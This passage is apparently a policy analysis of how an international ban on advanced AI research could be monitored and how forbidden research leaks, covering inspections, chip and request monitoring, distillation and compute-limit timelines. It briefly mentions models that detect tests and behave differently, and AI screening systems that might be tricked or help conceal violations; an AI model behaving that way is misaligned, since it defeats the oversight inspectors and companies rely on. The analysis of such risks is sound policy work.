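| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, checks on what models are asked to do |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Protection of model weights, methods and data |

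A declared high-risk organisation is one that has told inspectors about itself because it has the skills or resources for forbidden research, or because it does lawful work that resembles such research. OpenAI would be an example if it stopped developing new models but kept selling existing ones.

### Finding secret projects

Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites can't photograph, such as a hidden cluster or the purpose of an experiment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would cancel confidentiality contracts that prevent people from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to informants and their families. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such protections. Governments could set up a reporting scheme quickly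 because it needs no new technology.

How well it worked would depend on how many people knew the secret. If each of n people has a chance p of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)^n.

If each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, a project of 300 people has only about a 5% chance of staying secret for that year, while a project of ten has a 90% chance. The 1% is invented, and the real figure could be far lower in a police state. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, employed thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for well over a decade.

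Existing intelligence agencies can watch known AI laboratories and search for unknown ones. They might notice that a company with no obvious product is hiring specialists and renting chips, or intercept messages about a project. Nuclear treaties since the 1970s have protected this kind of monitoring. But AI research has a smaller physical footprint than a weapons programme, so agencies could miss a small project. Agencies can also raise false alarms. In 2002 American and British agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and their governments used that conclusion to justify an invasion.

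Interviews can reveal gaps between what researchers say they are doing and what their employers have declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff. The draft agreement would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have worked on forbidden topics or now work on related ones. An official from the researcher's own country could attend to prevent misconduct, but could also frighten the researcher into silence. Interviews could begin immediately, but they miss people who lie well. Scher suggests research into better lie detection, since scientists have not established that polygraphs, which the CIA uses on its staff, are reliable for screening.

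If these methods turn up a suspicious site, inspectors need to be able to enter it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, though none has ever done so. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. The AI draft would require a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after unanimous agreement by a council whose first members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of itself. It would be better to copy the chemical convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it.

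### Monitoring declared organisations

Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full time at American nuclear power plants, where they check logs and question staff. Auditors at an AI company could do the same, and might notice that a team officially working on products was testing new training methods. They would need specialist knowledge and a legal right to see everything. They would still miss work done elsewhere, which is a bigger problem than at a reactor because AI research consists mostly of text on computers.

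A company's consent is a poor substitute for that right. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far had most of its decisive evidence redacted. A planned check on how much computing the company used for safety was also dropped midway.

Inspectors could not read all the code at a large company, so Scher suggests that an AI system screen it, along with experiment logs and research documents. The system could alert inspectors that a file contains a new training method without showing them the file. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs, and these could be adapted. It would be harder to prove to a foreign government that the system has access to all the relevant code and that nobody has tricked it. The system might also be unreliable or even help conceal a violation.

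Human reviewers have similar trouble judging research. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare pairs of research proposals, chosen because people tended to agree about them. It estimates that a researcher matches the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. The researchers were judging quality, not legality, but a vague ban would require comparable judgments about which work matters.

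AI companies' monitoring of their own agents shows how little of the activity people can check. On the platform Anthropic uses most internally, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week. People read about 50 of these, which is at most about one in a million of all records. An inspectorate that read the same share would depend almost entirely on its software.

Planting violations in such a system is one way to test whether it works. American airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiners already know. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies, which would measure the share of planted flaws that both the software and the human reviewers miss. Inspectors enforcing a research ban could use the same test, though people and AI systems may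 both behave better when they suspect they are being tested.

A cheaper but weaker mechanism would be for several employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no forbidden work is taking place, much as American executives already certify company accounts. This would make it harder for one manager to hide a project, but would do little to stop a government from hiding one if it had chosen the signatories.

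### Checking what the chips do

At declared data centres, inspectors could review the code for each training run and look for methods that were unknown before the ban. This would catch a team that developed a method in secret and then tried to use it on a large public cluster, but not one that did both the research and the training on hidden chips. Scher still considers these reviews one of the most valuable mechanisms, because most of the world's computing capacity would be in declared facilities.

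Inspectors would also need to check that the operator ran the code they had approved. The operator could log all the work, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of it. Suppose they rerun 1% of the parts, and 300 parts contain forbidden work that a rerun would expose. The chance of missing all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Inspectors can therefore detect a long violation from a small sample, provided the log covers every chip.

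The closest precedent for having AI chips report on their own use is the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Current chips are not secure enough to report reliably when the owner is a hostile government, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop ones that are. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site. They might also slow the connections between groups of chips, which would hinder training more than running a finished model because training has needed much more communication. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken this technique, so the draft would restrict research into them.

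Software can also monitor what people ask existing models to do. It can scan requests, the model's answers and its use of tools, and flag work that looks like forbidden research. AI companies already do this to catch people seeking help with biological weapons, so extending it to AI research would be fairly easy. The software can miss disguised requests, and it can't monitor models running on undeclared chips. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so it is easier to hide. Proving to another country that the checks cover every model in use would be much harder than carrying them out.

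Inspectors could also test finished models for sudden, unexplained improvements, which would suggest that somebody had broken the rules on computing or research. But experts can't reliably predict how well a model should perform, and some models now detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a surprising score would only justify further investigation.

### What changes when AI does the research?

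Several of these mechanisms assume that a secret project needs human specialists, but AI companies increasingly do routine work without them. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's research and engineering at any one time. In 26% of the work, up from about 1% early in the year, an agent did most of the task from a general instruction while people supervised. In November, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the code the company added to its systems. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). Pistillo and colleagues put the figure at 5.7 in November. People still set the overall direction at both companies and approve the most important decisions.

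Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether AI systems can also choose good experiments. They wrote eight research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 human experts. A model or an expert proposed each experiment, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 GPU for up to 40 hours in total. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency had doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

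The experiments ran on a single H100 chip, which matters to inspectors as much as the score does because one H100 is far below any proposed limit. They also needed no human specialist to design or code them. But the models ran on other computers, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid for access to them. Monitoring requests to the models could have revealed the work, and two of the models did refuse one of the eight tasks. To avoid such monitoring, a secret project would need its own copy of a capable model and the chips to run it.

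The tasks were also easier than much real research, because each had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a completely new component, but neither did the human experts' solutions.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on questions without a clear score. They had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to tackle the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. They were poor at abandoning dead ends and at judging what was worth publishing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar split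 in companies' own tests, where models beat people at optimisation problems but often failed at complex debugging.

Agents did better on an AI safety problem with a measurable goal. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week.

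In late 2026, a secret project would still benefit from a few people who know which questions to ask, but it would need far fewer engineers. That makes whistleblowers less likely. By the earlier formula, cutting a team from 300 people to ten raises its chance of keeping the secret for a year from 5% to 90%. Intelligence agencies would also have less hiring and fewer salaries to notice.

If AI systems learn to do the rest of AI research, counting researchers will reveal very little about compliance. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading developer's present computing capacity could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if the systems cost about as much to run as today's. They find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing for experiments would slow such a workforce.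 If it would, chip monitoring would remain effective.

Automation also helps inspectors in some ways. An AI agent's instructions and actions can all be recorded, while a person can think without leaving a trace. Searching an AI system's work also raises fewer legal and moral objections than searching a person's. But these advantages apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since they could run both the experiments and the AI agents doing the research.

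Scher's first defence against this is to prevent anyone from training models capable of AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data. That would have been easier before such models existed. Governments can still try to stop the weights of the most capable models from spreading, but Scher doubts that companies could protect the weights from a determined state.

Governments could at least find out how far companies have automated AI research. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how independently agents carry out each type of task, how much computing power the agents can use without permission, and which decisions only people may make. They would also plant flawed proposals to see how many the human approvers reject. That test would be useful under the British draft ban on automated AI research, which might otherwise count an engineer's approval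 as human control even if the engineer hadn't read the proposal. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also recommend standard reports and consider independent audits. Companies now choose what to disclose and how to measure it.

### What would monitoring cost?

Researchers would bear the heaviest burden. Under the strictest mechanisms, employers would record everything researchers did on work computers, foreign officials would interview them, and governments would keep track of their jobs. Some would have to work in secure rooms without their phones. Staff with access to military secrets accept similar conditions, but they knew the rules when they chose that work, and most AI researchers did not.

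Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress lawful research. An official who can read researchers' messages could look for critics of the government as easily as for forbidden experiments. Proposed safeguards include warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted, and software that shows inspectors only possible violations. This software would protect privacy better than a human reader, as long as nobody could secretly add other topics to its search.

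Scher and colleagues answer the objection about repression by arguing that, without a ban, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it. This is a serious argument for readers who expect superintelligence soon. But they compare heavy monitoring with no ban, and don't show that a ban needs all of these powers.

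Inspection could expose companies' trade secrets, because training code contains their most valuable methods. The draft agreement forbids inspectors from removing storage devices from a training facility and requires a record of who has looked at the data. But it requires its technical body to give the United States and China all the information that body receives, unfiltered. Each country could therefore learn how the other's companies train their models. Automated review could reduce this risk if the technical body received only the software's conclusions, but both governments would first have to trust the same software.

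Whistleblower protections, voluntary interviews and public reports on automation expose little private information and could start before any treaty. Scher and colleagues propose a staged approach of this kind, beginning with transparency and adding inspections as governments become willing to accept them. But while governments wait, AI systems may become better researchers and more chips may spread beyond inspectors' reach, which would make the later stages harder and more intrusive.

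## How does forbidden research carry on, and what limits it?

A research ban usually leaves some people able and willing to continue. They can move to another country, find other funding, rename the project or learn what they need from related work that is still permitted. They can also use what others publish, hire people who know the methods, or copy a finished AI model by training on its answers. How much this leakage would weaken a ban on AI research depends on how fast the remaining researchers could make progress, which nobody has measured.

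### Another country

In 2015 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, treated a woman who carried a fatal mitochondrial disease. Zhang moved her genes into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, a procedure the FDA had not allowed in the United States. His team made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where, Zhang told *New Scientist*, "there are no rules". She had a boy in April 2016. The FDA sent Zhang a warning letter in August 2017.

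Leading AI research is harder to move than a few frozen embryos because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but it already happens in more than one country. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If only the United States stopped, Chinese developers would pass the American level within about a year at their past pace. They might slow down without American models to learn from, and they have far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

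*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* describes some critics' objection that a long ban would need a global police state. These critics expect research to move to places with fewer rules, and they expect better methods to make dangerous AI possible on a personal computer. The first worry is weaker while so few companies can make advanced chips, because a country without those chips could not quickly take over the work. The second depends on how fast methods improve under a ban.

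### Private money

A funding ban leaves the same experiment legal if other money pays for it, and a laboratory often has several sources of funding. In October 2022, Mohsan Saeed and colleagues at Boston University posted a study of why the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus causes milder disease. They had put Omicron's spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells, on the original strain. Gillum and Vogel (2022) reported that the hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, while Omicron killed none. Zimmer and Mueller pointed out that the hybrid was less lethal than the original strain, though headlines described a deadly new virus.

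In a statement quoted in The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research*, NIH said that its infectious disease institute had neither reviewed nor funded the experiments. Yet the study credited five NIH grants, and on 20 October NIH (2022) asked Boston University to explain them. Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied that the scientists should have cited only two, which had paid for shared equipment. The university had funded the study itself. The work drew on expertise and information from earlier NIH projects, according to *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories* in The Brink, the university's own news site.

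The head of the Boston team argued that it had no duty to report the experiment to NIH, but conceded that "it is a murky world", according to The Scientist's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*. The team may well have been right, because the rules applied only to the grant that paid for a particular experiment, even if federal money had helped to equip the laboratory and train its staff. Harvard Chan School (2022) listed this narrow scope among the gaps that experts wanted to close.

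A rule can instead apply to the laboratory, regardless of who funds the work. Boston requires high-containment laboratories to get approval from its public health commission, which had approved this project. In 1977 the neighbouring city of Cambridge made the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA binding on everyone in the city, including companies. This matters more for AI than for biology, because private investors fund nearly all leading AI research and a funding ban would barely affect it.

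### A new label

In September 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. The programme's office closed, but a classified annex to the spending law allowed some of the research to continue. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that major parts of the programme had moved to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, under the names Basketball and Topsail.

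Courts can test a claim that an activity is for research by examining the activity itself. The international moratorium on commercial whaling lets governments permit whaling for scientific research, and Japan used this exception for decades. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled, by 12 votes to 4, that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. The judges considered whether the programme's design suited its stated aims, not what Japanese officials privately wanted. They noted that the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers.

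An AI regulator could apply the same test. If a company says it is improving a customer service chatbot but runs hundreds of experiments on new training methods, the experiments don't fit the stated purpose. But the whaling case took almost four years, and Japan began a redesigned programme the year after it lost.

### Permitted work next door

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries enrich uranium for power stations. Raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to about 4% takes roughly 70% of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Governments cannot separate the permitted work from the forbidden kind, but they accept the risk because inspectors limit it by visiting the plants and measuring the uranium.

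Training data could play a similar role in AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, such as filtered text and examples written by other models. A company could improve its data without changing its training method. Scher thinks an agreement might restrict such improvements too, but expects them to be hard to define and detect.

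Exceptions for useful applications create another loophole. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an article on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, supports exceptions for medical AI with adequate oversight and without "dangerous generality". A medical team could meet both conditions and still find a cheaper way to train models of every kind. The draft treaty on the same website closes one loophole by restricting research into AI approaches other than machine learning, but this would extend the ban to people who have never trained a language model. Inspecting permitted work, as nuclear inspectors do, would block less lawful research than widening the ban's definition each time a loophole appears.

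### Publication: the cryptography controls

The US government spent more than 20 years trying to slow the spread of cryptography, with little effect on the research. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical method, now called RSA.

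In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional engineering society that discussing such work at international meetings could break the arms export rules. Stanford's lawyers worried about two of Hellman's students due to speak at a conference that October, so Hellman presented their papers for them. The MIT researchers, who had offered copies of their report to readers of *Scientific American*, delayed the mailing for some months and then sent out thousands. A journal printed the paper in February 1978.

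Officials then tried secrecy orders on patents. In 1978 they imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and another on inventors of a voice scrambler in Seattle. Both cases reached the newspapers, and the government withdrew the orders within months. From 1981 the NSA relied on researchers voluntarily sending it papers before publication. This also failed to keep a paper private in 1989, when the agency objected to Ralph Merkle of Xerox's work on new ciphers, but a reader passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

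A secret kept entirely inside government lasted longer. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, and in 1973 Clifford Cocks found essentially the method that became RSA. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but this delayed public knowledge of the method by only about four years, because the MIT researchers discovered it independently.

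The export controls affected products more than ideas. American companies could sell only weak encryption abroad, and in 1995 a French student broke the encryption in one browser's foreign version in eight days, using about 120 computers. Foreign companies supplied stronger encryption instead. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. By then Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit had put the controls on source code in doubt, and the government gave up most of them in 2000.

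The documented delays to publication therefore mostly lasted months, while strong encryption probably took years longer to reach ordinary users. AI research might be easier to delay, because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. Scher suggests having inspectors review sensitive papers before publication, and estimates that groups relying on open research might be several months behind the leaders. But other researchers may discover a withheld method for themselves.

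### People who carry the knowledge

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with knowledge of Urenco's centrifuge designs and a list of its suppliers, and led the programme that produced Pakistan's first weapons-grade uranium. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

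Most AI researchers who change employers do so legally, and companies compete openly to hire each other's staff. A few cases have involved theft. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Under a ban, a researcher could save a secret project months without taking any files, just by remembering which experiments had failed.

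### Copying a model through its outputs

To copy a model by distillation, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The developer never sees the original's weights. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% as much computing to train.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory accusing the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberInsider reports that the agencies described millions of requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US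 AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

China's commerce ministry responded the next day, arguing that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures. The foreign ministry also rejected the advisory (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

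The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, but its reply doesn't address how the companies allegedly got access. Anthropic had said in February that Chinese laboratories used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Lawfare. That averages about 670 per account, few enough for each to pass as an ordinary customer. The agencies' claim about the "core" of Chinese strategy is harder to assess. Epoch AI thinks distillation explains only part of how Chinese models have kept close to American ones.

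Distillation spreads existing abilities but does little to create new ones, because the copy learns from answers the original can already give. It would therefore weaken a limit on computing more than a limit on research. A developer could stay below 10^24 FLOP and still copy much of the ability of a model trained with a hundred times as much computing. Regulators could count the computing used to train the original toward the copy's total, which developers normally don't do. Companies can also check who their customers are and look for groups of accounts that ask related questions. Neither step helps once the weights are public, and since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have been only four months behind the best closed ones.

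### Has anyone measured how much research moves?

No published study appears to measure how much research moved elsewhere after a criminal ban. The closest evidence comes from a funding restriction in August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal money for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used publication records to estimate the effect. American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then largely recovered. Scientists at elite universities and those working with foreign partners led the recovery.

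This is good evidence that researchers find ways around a partial restriction within a few years, and that those with rich employers and foreign contacts find them first. It is weaker evidence about a ban backed by prison, because Bush's policy left the work legal if it was funded by other money. The pathogen projects that the US government suspended in 2025 could provide another test, but nobody seems to have tracked where the scientists went.

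### How long would a limit on computing last?

Suppose every government forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and everyone obeys. To match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, developers would need methods 100 times as efficient. If efficiency rises by a factor *g* each year, this takes

log 100 ÷ log *g* years.

The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is that *g* is about 2.5, so efficiency doubles every nine months and a hundredfold gain takes five years. Tadepalli's range for *g*, from about 1.5 to 7.5, means a hundredfold gain could take from 11 years down to two. The estimate combines three studies of training with one of the computing needed to run a finished model, so it applies only roughly to a limit on training.

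Other estimates differ even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability. It uses three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with computing alone, and attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods. Its central estimate of the gain from better methods is sixfold a year, but the results range from no gain to fiftyfold depending on which family is used. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

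At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of 1.6 times a year if the data and model size stay the same. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. That is the relevant rate if the 10^26 FLOP model exists and others can study or distil it.

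A research ban is meant to slow this progress. If a share *e* of the former research effort remains, the time becomes

log 100 ÷ (*e*^λ × log *g*) years,

where λ describes how strongly progress depends on effort. If λ is 1, progress falls in proportion to effort, so a tenth of the effort gives a tenth of the speed. If λ is 0.5, progress falls with the square root, and a tenth of the effort gives about a third of the speed. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, which is a reason to expect λ below 1.

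| Source of the yearly gain | Gain | Years at full effort | Years at a tenth, in proportion | Years at a tenth, square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 10 | 98 | 31 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 5 | 50 | 16 |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | 3× | 4 | 42 | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.6 | 26 | 8 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| MIRI | 60× | 1.1 | 11 | 4 |

Nobody has established either relation, because nobody has observed AI research shrinking to a tenth of its size. In the available data, staff, computing and efficiency all grew together, so Tadepalli can estimate their combined movement but cannot separate λ from the rate at which new ideas become harder to find.

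That second effect could make a ban much more effective than the table suggests. By Tadepalli's figures, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. A hundredfold gain would take 74 times as much research as people have ever done. Because staff numbers have grown about 2.4-fold a year, all past research amounts to little more than one year's work at the present level. With no further growth in staff, the hundredfold gain would take about 85 years at full effort and 850 years at a tenth of that effort. If λ is 0.5, those times fall to 18 and 56 years.

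Limits on computing may also slow the improvement of methods. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain in very small training runs (about 10^16 FLOP), less than the gain from better hardware. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured progress may have come from using a few good methods in ever larger runs. If so, progress would slow once the runs stopped growing.

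AI agents could have the opposite effect, because a secret project with enough chips could replace missing staff with copies of a capable model. All these calculations include only human effort. A single discovery as important as the transformer would also make any smooth projection wrong.

The remaining share of effort is just as uncertain. Scher expects a ban to reduce effort on leading AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls this an informal and speculative figure that depends on credible enforcement. At 1%, Tadepalli's rate gives 500 years if progress slows in proportion to effort, and 50 years if it slows with the square root of effort. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, suggests that making it illegal to publish new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people", but offers no data. Even if that were right, the remaining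 researchers could include those at a well-funded state laboratory, who would contribute far more than their share of the headcount.

### Which remedies would reduce leakage most?

Wide treaty membership would close the largest gap, since a government that stays outside can offer researchers money, chips and legal protection together. The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer gave countries a reason to join by restricting members' trade in those substances with non-members, and every UN member state eventually did. An AI agreement could restrict trade in chips the same way. But joining a treaty doesn't guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could detect the rise by measuring the gas in the air, but no comparable measurement would reveal a secret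 experiment on a few chips.

Countries can also restrict what their people do abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and American engineers soon left several Chinese companies. Such rules work best on people who want to keep their passports and return home. They can also deter lawful work. Germany's stem cell law of 2002 left scientists unsure whether they could be prosecuted for joining projects abroad that used newer cell lines, and in 2008 parliament limited the penalties to work done in Germany.

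Paying researchers to do other work is a little-known way to limit forbidden research, but some evidence suggests it helps. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to keep weapons scientists from selling their skills. It opened in 1994 and paid tens of thousands of them to do civilian research. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and those with Western grants were less willing. The survey measured only what scientists said they would do. American auditors also found in 2007 that more than half of the scientists paid by a similar US programme had never claimed any weapons experience.

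Paying AI researchers would cost more than paying Soviet scientists did, because the Soviet scientists had lost most of their income, while leading AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year. Paying $1 million a year to each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies would cost $5 billion a year, which is much less than those companies spend on chips. Finding work that uses their skills without advancing the forbidden research would be harder. Safety research is the obvious choice, but it can also make AI more capable.

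Publication limits are cheaper, but evidence from cryptography suggests they delay the spread of knowledge by only months or a few years, and they also keep it from people working on defences. They would be most useful for the rare method that saves a great deal of computing, provided officials recognised it before it was published.

Stigma costs governments almost nothing and works in places that inspectors don't reach. A researcher who expects colleagues to be horrified will find it hard to recruit them, and each person approached might report the project. But several scientists suspected what He Jiankui was planning and kept quiet. Stigma is weakest where the state honours the work. Soviet biological weapons scientists had good pay, comfortable housing and assurances that the Americans were doing the same work.
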